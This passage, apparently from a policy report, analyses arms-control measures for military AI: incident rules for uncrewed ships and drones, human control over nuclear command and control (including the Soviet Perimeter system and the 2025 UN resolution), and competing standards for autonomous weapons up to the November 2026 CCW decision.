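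A few people in a small boat could lift the glider out of the water, whereas to take a crewed warship, the Chinese sailors would have had to board it and overpower its crew, which could have started a battle. Even the 1972 agreement would have been little help, since it covers submarines only when they are on the surface and does not mention small underwater drones.

On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 surveillance drone over the Black Sea. They dumped fuel on it and flew in front of it, and one struck its propeller. Its operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied a collision and said the drone had entered an area it had declared closed because of the war in Ukraine. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* argues that the pilots' behaviour would have broken the 1972 agreement if the MQ-9 had carried a crew. The agreement defines aircraft as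 "manned", so it did not protect the drone.

The later agreements do not fully close the gap:

| Arrangement | Does it cover uncrewed craft? |
|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | Not aircraft. Ships are doubtful, because its definition of a warship requires a crew |
| Dangerous Military Activities Agreement (1989) | Yes, but the rule against hampering applies only in areas both sides have designated |
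| US-China consultative agreement (1998) | The two sides can discuss them at meetings |
| US-China rules of behaviour (2014 and 2015) | Not adequately, so specialists have proposed amendments |

The 1989 ban on interfering with control networks matters more for remotely piloted aircraft than for crewed ones. A pilot whose radio is jammed can still fly home, but a remotely piloted aircraft that loses its link can only follow the instructions its designers gave it for that situation.

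The absence of a crew also affects how a craft behaves near a rival, as Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre discuss in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A captain can follow a vague order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, and can disregard the order if the situation changes. An autonomous boat follows its programming even when the result is foolish. If it loses contact with its operators, they cannot recall it, even after their government has agreed to a ceasefire.

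A rival may also provoke an uncrewed craft on purpose, to learn how its software reacts.

### Are governments more relaxed about losing machines?

Governments have generally reacted mildly to losing a drone. After the Black Sea collision, the United States protested, published video of the interception and resumed its flights. In June 2019, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, President Trump called off air strikes on Iran that might have killed an estimated 150 people. He said they were "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". By contrast, the 2001 collision near Hainan Island, which killed a Chinese pilot, led to a standoff over the American crew.

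These cases are too few and too different to show how much the absence of a crew mattered. Experiments offer a better comparison, because researchers can vary whether there is a crew and keep everything else the same. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames with military officers and other security professionals, and found that teams retaliated less severely after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. But players do not face angry voters or grieving families, so the difference might be larger in reality.

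CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) tested possible rules for uncrewed craft in a tabletop exercise simulating a US-China crisis. It concluded that one or both governments might set the rules aside in a severe crisis, because uncrewed craft would give them a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. A leader could sink a drone boat to show resolve without killing anyone, and the other side could respond in kind.

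Mild reactions to dangerous passes at drones can raise the overall risk of retaliation if they encourage more passes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fighters make 10 dangerous passes a year at crewed aircraft, and that each has a 4 per cent chance of leading to armed retaliation, for an average of 0.4 retaliations a year. If the aircraft are drones, the chance might fall to 1 per cent, but pilots who expect little response might make 50 passes, for an average of 0.5. Nobody has measured the fall in risk per pass or the rise in the number of passes well enough to say which effect is larger.

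An encounter with an uncrewed craft can still endanger people. The Russian pilot who hit the MQ-9 could have died, and Moscow might then have treated the collision as an American attack.

### A proposed agreement on autonomous incidents

In their 2021 paper, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled partly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave around another country's forces. It could also require governments to share information about deployments in disputed areas and consult after incidents, perhaps over a hotline. As companion measures, they discussed marking autonomous craft and closing some areas to them. They offered these ideas as a starting point for research and did not draft a treaty.

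#### Keeping a distance

Horowitz and Scharre did not suggest a particular distance. Their main argument for rules of behaviour is that outsiders can see where a drone goes, even though they cannot inspect its software. A navy that ignored a distance rule could get a closer look at a rival's ships, disrupt the rival's exercises or test how the rival's drones respond. The rival would normally notice, at least on the surface and in the air, and could bring radar tracks and video to the yearly meeting. The two sides might still argue about which craft had approached the other.

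Horowitz and Scharre want rules that a state would harm itself by breaking. For example, they suggest that governments could declare that their autonomous craft will never fire first but will fire back, which would give each side a reason not to shoot. But a state that secretly programmed a drone to shoot first would gain a surprise attack, and the other side could not detect the cheating until it was too late.

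Even visible rules fail if following them puts a state at too great a disadvantage. In the First World War, submarines that surfaced to follow the traditional rules for stopping merchant ships exposed themselves to attack, and Germany turned to sinking ships without warning.

#### Marking autonomous craft

Uncrewed craft could use paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast to show that they are operating autonomously. A nearby captain would then know not to expect a human reply, and might keep further away. A rival could easily see the marking but could not tell whether it was true, because a remotely piloted boat and an autonomous one can look identical. The 2024 CNAS report lists the accuracy of such markings as something states probably cannot verify.

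A government might falsely mark a piloted drone as autonomous so that it could later blame an aggressive manoeuvre on the software, or mark an autonomous one as piloted to conceal what its software can do. Markings made in good faith could also mislead, since many craft switch between piloted and autonomous modes during a mission.

A signal for loss of control would be more useful. Ships that cannot manoeuvre properly already show two red lights, one above the other, and CNAS recommends a way for uncrewed craft to indicate that their operators have lost control. Operators might be tempted to use the signal falsely before sending a craft into forbidden waters. Observers could check whether the craft then drifted or kept to a simple course, but a well-programmed drone could imitate either behaviour.

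#### Responsibility for what the machine does

Horowitz and Scharre want to reduce doubt about whether a person intended a drone's actions, but they propose no separate clause on responsibility. Such a clause could make the state that deploys a craft responsible for any damage it causes, whether or not anyone ordered the act. Space law has a similar rule for damage on the ground. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars towards the clean-up, and neither country had to establish anyone's intentions.

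A state could escape the clause by denying that the drone was its own, or by hiring a company to operate it. The other side might not be able to prove that the state was responsible. CNAS notes that many countries buy the same models and that outsiders often cannot tell a navy's craft from a contractor's. Recovered wreckage or intercepted signals might help, but revealing them could expose intelligence methods. The rule would need to cover contractors and coastguards as well as navies to avoid the weakness Pedrozo found in the 1972 agreement.

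#### Closed areas

Governments could agree to keep autonomous craft out of demilitarised zones, airliner routes or waters that several countries claim. A state that cheated could monitor the area or strengthen its claim to it by maintaining a presence. Radar would probably detect a large drone aircraft or boat, but small underwater craft could go unnoticed for months. A ban on all uncrewed craft would be easier to check than one on autonomous craft alone, because observers would not need to know how a craft was controlled.

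Closed areas are hardest to agree on where they would help most. If the United States kept its drones out of China's exclusive economic zone, China could present this as acceptance of its legal position. Closing an area unilaterally can make matters worse, as in the Black Sea, where Russia cited its own closed area to justify the interception.

#### Notice of deployments

If a navy announced that autonomous boats would operate in a disputed area next week, its rival could ask beforehand how they would react to a warship. But the navy could leave some boats out of the notice to preserve surprise or conduct secret surveillance. The rival would discover the omission only if it found one of those boats, and it might then suspect that the navy was planning an attack.

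### Changing the rules already in force

The proposal has received little study by the standards of arms control. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study it. At an expert workshop that followed, one participant thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than on all previous days combined.

CNAS's 2024 report recommends starting from existing US-China agreements. The United States would first announce that its uncrewed craft will follow a set of rules, ideally with allies such as Japan and Australia. It would then seek small changes to those agreements through the existing maritime talks. A fuller agreement could follow, with radio frequencies for contacting uncrewed craft, a ban on blinding their navigation sensors and a promise not to put nuclear weapons on them.

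The working group planned for 2027 would be a natural place to discuss such changes. There is some Chinese interest in the idea. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, cited the 1972 agreement when he called for confidence-building measures that included military AI. Xi also called for mechanisms to prevent crises when he met Trump and the Russian president in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Global Times. The three leaders' joint declaration committed them in general terms to strategic stability. The military AI hotline that Tianjiao Jiang proposed in 2026 would help officers explain a collision between drones, but it would not provide rules for avoiding one.

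Under CNAS's fuller agreement, either government could exempt its uncrewed craft from every rule except the nuclear ban, at any time and for as long as it considered necessary. This option would make the rules easier for both armed forces to accept, but it would also let either side drop them just as a crisis began. The American lawyer in 1980, by contrast, had argued that a month of trouble at sea was a reason to go ahead with the meeting.

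## Human control over nuclear weapons

Nuclear powers have made more progress on who should decide to use nuclear weapons than on how uncrewed craft should behave at sea. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That decision is one of several steps between a satellite detecting a missile and the launch of another in return, and AI could do much of the work in the other steps without contradicting their statement.

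### From sensor to launch

Lora Saalman of SIPRI compared official policy with technical and media reports in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026). She found that the United States publishes far more than China about its nuclear command. Much of the evidence on China comes from research papers, contracts and news reports, which can describe experiments as well as equipment in service. Her survey does not cover Russia, which reveals little about AI in its nuclear forces.

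When sensors detect a possible launch, AI could merge tracks from several radars and predict where a warhead will land. The China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a Chinese state missile maker, began work in 2015 on combining radar data with deep learning. Researchers at a Chinese air force academy have reportedly used AI to predict the paths of hypersonic glide vehicles. Neither project shows that China's nuclear warning centres rely on such software.

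General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions. He also said the command needed more data scientists and spoke of bridging "the gap toward adopting" AI in nuclear systems, which suggests the work was at an early stage.

AI could also help officers interpret the signals by comparing them with intelligence about the enemy's forces and estimating the probability of an attack. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when rivals do not trust each other. But the Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying has warned that if AI in nuclear control systems is opaque, officials could doubt its output in an emergency.

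Planners also prepare strike options for the leader, and AI could match weapons to targets, revise the plan as mobile launchers move, and rank the options. Cotton said in October 2024 that AI would improve his command's decisions but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". None of the three governments has announced that it uses software to draft nuclear strike options.

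In the United States, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine also reserves that decision for the president. In China, the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, holds this authority. Saalman cites a study for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute, which concluded that the commission's order would probably bypass the regional commands and go to the launch units.

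AI could help an order reach nuclear forces by finding working communications links or detecting intruders. In 2020, a branch of the Chinese military reportedly placed an order for an AI-based system to warn of cyber threats. Saalman lists the US Air Force's nuclear communications equipment among the systems where AI may help find faults.

After crews launch a weapon, software may steer it. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and Saalman thinks AI could improve its ability to hit moving ships. Weapons with both roles complicate any rule on human control, because the United States promises "human control" for nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over conventional force.

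Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. An American delegate complained in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that Russia had tested it during that year's disarmament debates. Like a ballistic missile, Poseidon could not be recalled. But a missile arrives within about half an hour, while Poseidon might travel for days, largely out of radio contact, even as the governments at war were trying to end the fighting.

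### Deciding on information a machine has selected

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France made a broader promise than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024. They committed themselves to human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The difference matters at almost every step:

| Step | What AI could do | "The decision to use" (2024) | "Informing and executing" (2022) |
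|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a launch | Classify sensor data | Not covered | Covered if critical |
| Judge whether it is an attack | Combine reports and estimate the probability | Not covered | Covered if critical |
| Prepare options | Choose targets and rank plans | Not covered | Covered if critical |
| Decide | Recommend or choose | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Send the order | Find links and check codes | Not clearly covered | Covered if critical |
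| Launch and steer the weapon | Fire it or guide it | Firing without a human decision is ruled out | Firing is covered; guidance is doubtful |

Neither promise defines its terms. A government could say that a program that filters radar data is not critical because an officer looks at the result, even though the officer never sees what the program discarded.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 sensor and intelligence reports arrive during a crisis and a president's staff have time to read 50. Ten of the reports show that the apparent attack is a false alarm. If software ranks reports by how strongly they point to an attack, the staff would see none of those ten. The president would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as the 2024 promise requires, but would have almost no reason to doubt that an attack was under way.

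Removing the software would not solve the problem. If the staff picked 50 reports at random, they would have only about a 5 per cent chance of reading any of the ten. A program that searched for contradictions could put all ten at the top. Staff have always selected what leaders see, and the important issues are the criteria they use and whether anyone can challenge the selection. A president can ask an adviser what he left out, but designers would have to build in a way to ask software the same question, and officers with only a few minutes and prone to automation bias might not ask it.

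The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* argues that AI in nuclear operations will probably increase the risk of miscalculation because people will lose effective control over decisions. The forecast is plausible, but no public evidence from a working nuclear command system yet supports or refutes it.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

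The nearest precedent for automated nuclear retaliation is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985. Soviet leaders feared that a surprise attack could kill them or cut their communications before they could order a response. Perimeter's best-documented component is a set of command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. They would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to any surviving missiles. In a November 1984 test, a command rocket sent such an order and a ballistic missile launched in response.

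Most of what outsiders know about how the Soviet Perimeter system worked comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command, and from the researcher Bruce Blair and the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed people involved. In their accounts, leaders would activate Perimeter during a crisis. Officers in a deep bunker would then check whether they had advance permission, whether they had lost contact with the leadership, and whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If all three were true, the officers would launch the system's command rockets.

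Hoffman reports that the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and rejected it. The best available accounts therefore contradict the popular story that Perimeter would start a nuclear war with nobody involved. These accounts also describe fixed conditions and simple sensors, which have little in common with modern AI.

The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. How it works now is secret, and claims that Russia has added AI or removed the officers are rumours. That uncertainty is useful for making threats. On 31 July 2025, the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the "dead hand" in an online quarrel with President Trump. The next day, Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

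Yarynich thought Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who trusted it could wait to see whether a warning was real, because retaliation would follow even if he died. But during a crisis, a sensor error or communications failure could accidentally satisfy some of the system's conditions for launch, leaving a few officers to prevent a catastrophe.

Perimeter also exposes a weakness in Biden and Xi's promise, which does not specify when a person must decide. A government could build a fully automatic system and argue that its leader had made the decision by switching it on the day before. To rule this out, an agreement would have to require a person to authorise the launch after evidence of an attack arrives. Such a rule might also prohibit some advance instructions to commanders, which nuclear powers value as insurance against losing their leaders.

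### What governments have promised

None of the commitments is a treaty, and they differ in who can change them:

| Commitment | Main wording | Form and legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Joint paper for an NPT conference; politically binding only |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for the same critical actions | Government policy, which a president can change |
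| US bill, 2023 | No federal money for launches by autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control" | Never became law |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Accounts of a meeting; politically binding only |
| US defence act, December 2024 | AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | Law, but a statement of policy without a penalty |
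| Russian nuclear doctrine, 2024 | The president takes the decision to use nuclear weapons | Presidential decree, which does not mention AI |

The 2022 paper also promised procedures that would give leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options in a crisis. Such procedures address the pressure on decisions more directly than a rule about who gives the order. The American government then tried to spread the wording on human control by including it in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but dropped it from the version it opened to other countries that November, according to SIPRI.

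Democrats and a Republican in Congress backed the 2023 bill, which would have barred spending on autonomous weapons that launch nuclear weapons, or select targets for them, without meaningful human control. Because the bill dealt with launching and targeting, it would have done little about software that interprets warning data. The 2024 act is broader in principle, since it refers to nuclear safeguards and checking orders, but it forbids nothing specific.

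Cotton repeated the "in the loop" policy to the Senate two months after Trump returned to office. The new administration did not publish a nuclear posture review in 2025, and Saalman concluded that it had neither reaffirmed the 2022 wording in one nor explicitly overturned it.

China's position has become less specific. Its November 2025 arms control white paper calls for "relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, much as its 2021 paper did, and does not single out nuclear weapons. Saalman takes this as a sign that the Chinese position is ambiguous and open to change. The white paper does not withdraw Xi's agreement with Biden, but a Chinese official could cite it to say that the general principle is the policy.

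Russia has not made a comparable promise about AI. Its doctrine specifies who decides to use nuclear weapons, but not whether a leader could delegate that decision to an automatic system in advance or what software may do before that decision. According to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly said they intended to keep human control over nuclear use.

### The United Nations vote of 2025

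On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, proposed by Mexico. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands "human control and oversight" over the command systems themselves until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies stating that these systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution does not bind states, and Mexico stressed that it created no new body and cost nothing.

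The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Its disarmament committee had earlier voted 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The eight opponents in committee, which the disarmament group lists in its *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, were Argentina, Burundi and six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea). China abstained, and *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) observes that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

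Russia gave the fullest reasons. Its delegate said at the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) that the nuclear uses of AI should be discussed mainly by states with nuclear weapons and should not be separated from strategic stability as a whole. He called the initiative premature because countries had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so they could interpret any promise differently. The lack of shared definitions is a real problem, but Russia could have proposed some, and waiting for full agreement also keeps its own options open.

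The American, British and French votes are harder to explain, because the resolution quotes their 2022 promise with approval, although it attributes the promise only to Britain and France. The resolution also goes further than the promise by covering whole command systems rather than critical actions, and by calling on governments to publish how they apply the rule.

Of the three allies, only the United States also voted against a broader resolution on military AI. Its delegation said the resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United Nations account of the vote lists five countries that opposed the broader resolution, and Britain and France are not among them. Their objection therefore seems to have concerned AI's application to nuclear weapons more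 than UN discussion of AI.

Some countries without nuclear weapons also had doubts. Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text confused general computer faults with faults specific to AI, and might overstate how directly an AI error could cause a nuclear incident. Egypt supported the text but regretted that Mexico had weakened the draft to win over nuclear powers that rejected it anyway.

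In September 2024, China declined to endorse a Seoul summit declaration that stressed human control over nuclear use. Two months later, Xi agreed to a similar principle with Biden. This suggests that the forum matters to China as well as the wording. China may prefer to make such promises to an equal rather than to a gathering it regards as Western-led.

### Proposals to go further

Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, wants other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, to join the 2024 promise and the United Nations to take it up, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He also wants China and the United States to add detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risks. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and wants the two governments to agree on red lines instead.

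Britain and France would give up nothing by joining the commitment Biden and Xi agreed on, since their own is already broader. Participation by Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea would matter more. Indian officials refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons with Saalman, although retired Indian officers have recommended human oversight. A version acceptable to all nine nuclear-armed states might have to be even vaguer.

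Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings and Tsinghua talks, gave a reason for optimism in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). He said that norms against the spread of nuclear weapons began between two powers and later reached others. The UN resolution partly fits that pattern, because it cites the Biden-Xi promise and urges other countries to make similar promises. But most of the states that would have to make those promises voted against the resolution.

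Other proposals would limit AI's role in attacks on nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only people should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. AsiaOne reported in September 2026 that Tianjiao Jiang had proposed red lines against AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems and against AI deciding to use nuclear weapons. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare.

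Both rules address a danger that the 2024 promise does not cover. If an AI agent disables part of a warning network, people on both sides may still control every launch decision, but one side will be deciding with incomplete warning information. Either rule would still allow an attack that a person had ordered, which makes the rules easier for armed forces to accept, because a government planning for war may want the option of disrupting an enemy's command system, which might also direct conventional forces.

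It is hard to decide which actions a person has started. In the hypothetical case, Country A's cyber agent entered an early-warning network by mistake, and nobody had chosen to attack that network. Sisson's rule could prevent such an intrusion only if it also required engineers to restrict which networks an agent can enter, and if commanders kept agents away from networks connected to nuclear systems. Jiang's red line would need to cover intrusions as well as attacks, because the victim may be unable to tell spying from sabotage.

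Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy. Russia also points to the lack of a definition, but Jiang treats it as a reason to negotiate. A total ban on cyber operations against nuclear command would avoid the question of who started an attack, but intelligence agencies would lose a source of warning, and each government would suspect the other of continuing them.

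### Is the promise worth anything?

When Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 not to let machines launch nuclear weapons, they arguably ruled out something neither was planning, without restricting the uses of AI that their armed forces do want. The American policy of keeping a human in the loop predates their meeting, and the Chinese Communist Party guards its control over the armed forces too closely to hand nuclear launches to software.

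The criticism is largely right about 2024, but automated retaliation still has some appeal. Soviet leaders seriously considered it when they feared a surprise attack. In 2019, two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States might need an AI-based "dead hand" because new weapons left the president too little time to respond. General Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected the use of AI in nuclear command and control. A promise made while it is easy to make could become useful if warning times shrink, since a government would have to break its word openly or hide what it was building. But this promise is not legally binding, so it would offer limited protection.

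Supporters also say the promise gives later talks a starting point. Scharre and Depp, in War on the Rocks, call it a valuable first step but say much work remains. The UN resolution, Sun's plan and the Sisson and Jiang proposals have all used or extended it. Perry World House adds that armed forces adopt technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could still shape systems that will be changing for years.

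The promise has so far been more useful to diplomats and scholars than as a basis for new commitments by Washington and Beijing. The two governments have not published a definition of human control or named the steps it covers, and China's white paper returned to more general language. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention the wider agreement on military decisions that Bessent described.

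Saalman suggests discussing what AI does in particular systems, because outsiders can compare those functions more easily than official phrases. American and Chinese officials could tell each other, for example, whether software may discard a warning report before an officer sees it, or whether a person must always give new approval for a launch order after an attack is detected. To answer, each government would have to reveal more about its most secret equipment than it did in making the 2024 promise.

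## Limits on autonomous weapons and other military AI

When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they may have extended the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to war in general. The American account comes from Treasury Secretary Bessent, who described the understanding on television the next day. He used the administration's term "SI" for AI, and AsiaOne quotes three versions from the interview:

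- people should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version would cover a patrol drone that decides to follow a warship. The other two probably would not.

China has not described the understanding in the same way. As Xinhua reported it, Xi's call for human control over AI did not mention armed forces. Foreign Minister Wang Yi had used almost the same words with two American visitors four weeks earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Xi may therefore have been restating an existing Chinese position. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents discussed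 superintelligence without defining it.

Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, but China could later deny having agreed to anything about military AI. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The word "major" leaves out many events that could start an unintended war. A drone that strays into closed airspace or a cyber agent that enters the wrong network is not a major operation, but a rival might respond to either as if it were.

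"Involved" could mean that a person approved the plan a week earlier, launched the weapons, confirmed each target, or watched the attack with the power to cancel it. Bessent's third version concerns only the launch. Even the rapid American air campaign against Iran would satisfy it, because people ordered the campaign.

### Judgement, control and China's five features

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. American diplomats have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the setting and even the different functions of a single weapon. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where,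 when and against what to use the weapon.

The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. It exempts some systems, including supervised defences that protect ships and bases from missile salvos, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask for instructions. These rules are internal policy, so a later administration can rewrite them without asking Congress.

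Many governments and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British disarmament group Article 36 introduced to the debate in 2013 and that has no agreed definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has given one of the most detailed versions. In 2021 it proposed banning autonomous weapons that attack people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would allow others only against military equipment, for a limited time, in a limited area without civilians, and with a person able to intervene and switch them off. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) repeated the call for meaningful human control during that November's talks in Geneva.

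China has supported a ban since 2018, but only on using autonomous weapons, which it describes very narrowly. Its 2018 paper lists five features: the weapon is lethal, it acts without human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills regardless of the circumstances, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. A 2022 paper calls weapons with these features "unacceptable". It calls a weapon acceptable, even a highly autonomous one, if people can suspend it at any time and it complies with international law.

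Few armed forces would want a weapon that attacks anything and nobody can stop. A ban on weapons with all five features would therefore require China to give up almost nothing. The analyst Elsa Kania pointed out in 2018 that the Chinese air force publicised a contest for autonomous drone swarms on the same day China's diplomats announced support for a ban.

### The same drone swarm under each standard

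Suppose a commander sends 40 drones to destroy air defences in a 30-by-20-kilometre area. Their software can recognise six types of radar and missile launcher. The drones divide the area between them and attack whatever they recognise, without a human approving each attack. Operators can recall them by radio but expect jamming to cut the link within minutes. After two hours, any remaining drones disarm themselves and land.

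| Standard | Is the swarm allowed? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it | Probably | A person launched the operation |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Probably, after testing and senior review | The commander chose the target types, area and time limit |
| Meaningful human control, ICRC version | Doubtful | Nobody can intervene once jamming begins |
| Meaningful human control, if a person must approve each target | No | The drones choose individual targets |
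| China's 2018 and 2022 papers | Not "unacceptable" | The drones attack only certain equipment and stop after two hours |

The swarm is not clearly acceptable to China either. Once jamming begins, nobody can suspend it "at any time", so it falls between the two categories, and China does not explain in its papers how such weapons should be treated. A Chinese official could call an American swarm uncontrolled but defend an identical Chinese one on the grounds that it has a timer.

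Requiring a person to approve each target might be fast enough. If all 40 drones found targets within the same five minutes and each approval took 30 seconds, four operators could handle them. The jamming is the greater obstacle, because nobody can approve a target without a link to the drone. Commanders would then have to choose between letting the drones attack without approval and having them return without firing.

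Tianjiao Jiang has called for a shared definition of meaningful human control, which could help with this kind of disagreement. American and Chinese officials might make more progress by discussing a case like the swarm than by arguing about the phrase. They could ask, for example, whether a drone that loses contact may still choose its own targets, and for how long.

Even a shared definition might do little for strategic stability, because these standards come mainly from a debate about civilians and the laws of war. Suppose one radar in the area is also used to detect nuclear missiles. It is military equipment, it stands far from any town, and the commander has approved attacks on radars of its type. Under the American directive, the swarm could destroy it. A person approving each target might also allow the attack without knowing about the radar's nuclear role. The enemy could conclude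 from the loss of the radar that a nuclear strike was coming.

One possible limit would keep early-warning radars and nuclear launchers off the target lists of autonomous weapons. It would restrict armed forces much less than a general ban. But governments would have to reveal which sites need protection, and either side might falsely claim that an ordinary air-defence radar was part of its nuclear warning system.

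### What the major powers have signed

In February 2023 the United States proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Nearly 60 states had endorsed the final version by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration asks armed forces to review the legality of AI systems, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and train staff against automation bias. It also asks them to test systems throughout their service and be able to switch off any that behave unexpectedly. The declaration is not legally binding and closely follows existing American policy, so the United States gave up little by endorsing it.

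The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. China declined to endorse the more detailed text from the 2024 summit in Seoul. In February 2026, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

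The UN General Assembly has also passed yearly non-binding resolutions on autonomous weapons by large majorities, including 152 votes to 4 in 2023 and 166 to 3 in 2024.

| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Proposed it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
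| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN resolutions, 2023 and 2024 | For | Abstained | Against |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |

Russia's position has hardly changed, but the United States changed its position after Trump returned to office and has since withheld support even from non-binding texts that resemble its own policy. The Shenzhen understanding is therefore more surprising, and perhaps more valuable if both governments confirm it. It also suggests that the administration objects partly to large international forums, as China seems to, and might accept terms in a bilateral deal that it rejects at the UN.

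### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The main forum for binding rules is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) has done most of the drafting. From 2023, its task was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, 2025). The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally described LAWS as combinations of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The invented swarm fits that description, as would many weapons that lack China's five features, but the description does not prohibit any weapon.

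In its 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly asked the CCW parties to complete these elements "with a view to future negotiations". The expert group's chair told a UN preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The parties then had to decide at their November conference whether to begin negotiating a treaty.

On 21 November, the parties gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The parties will wait until the instrument is drafted to decide whether it should be legally binding. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the work should establish which weapons international law already forbids and which ones states could simply regulate.

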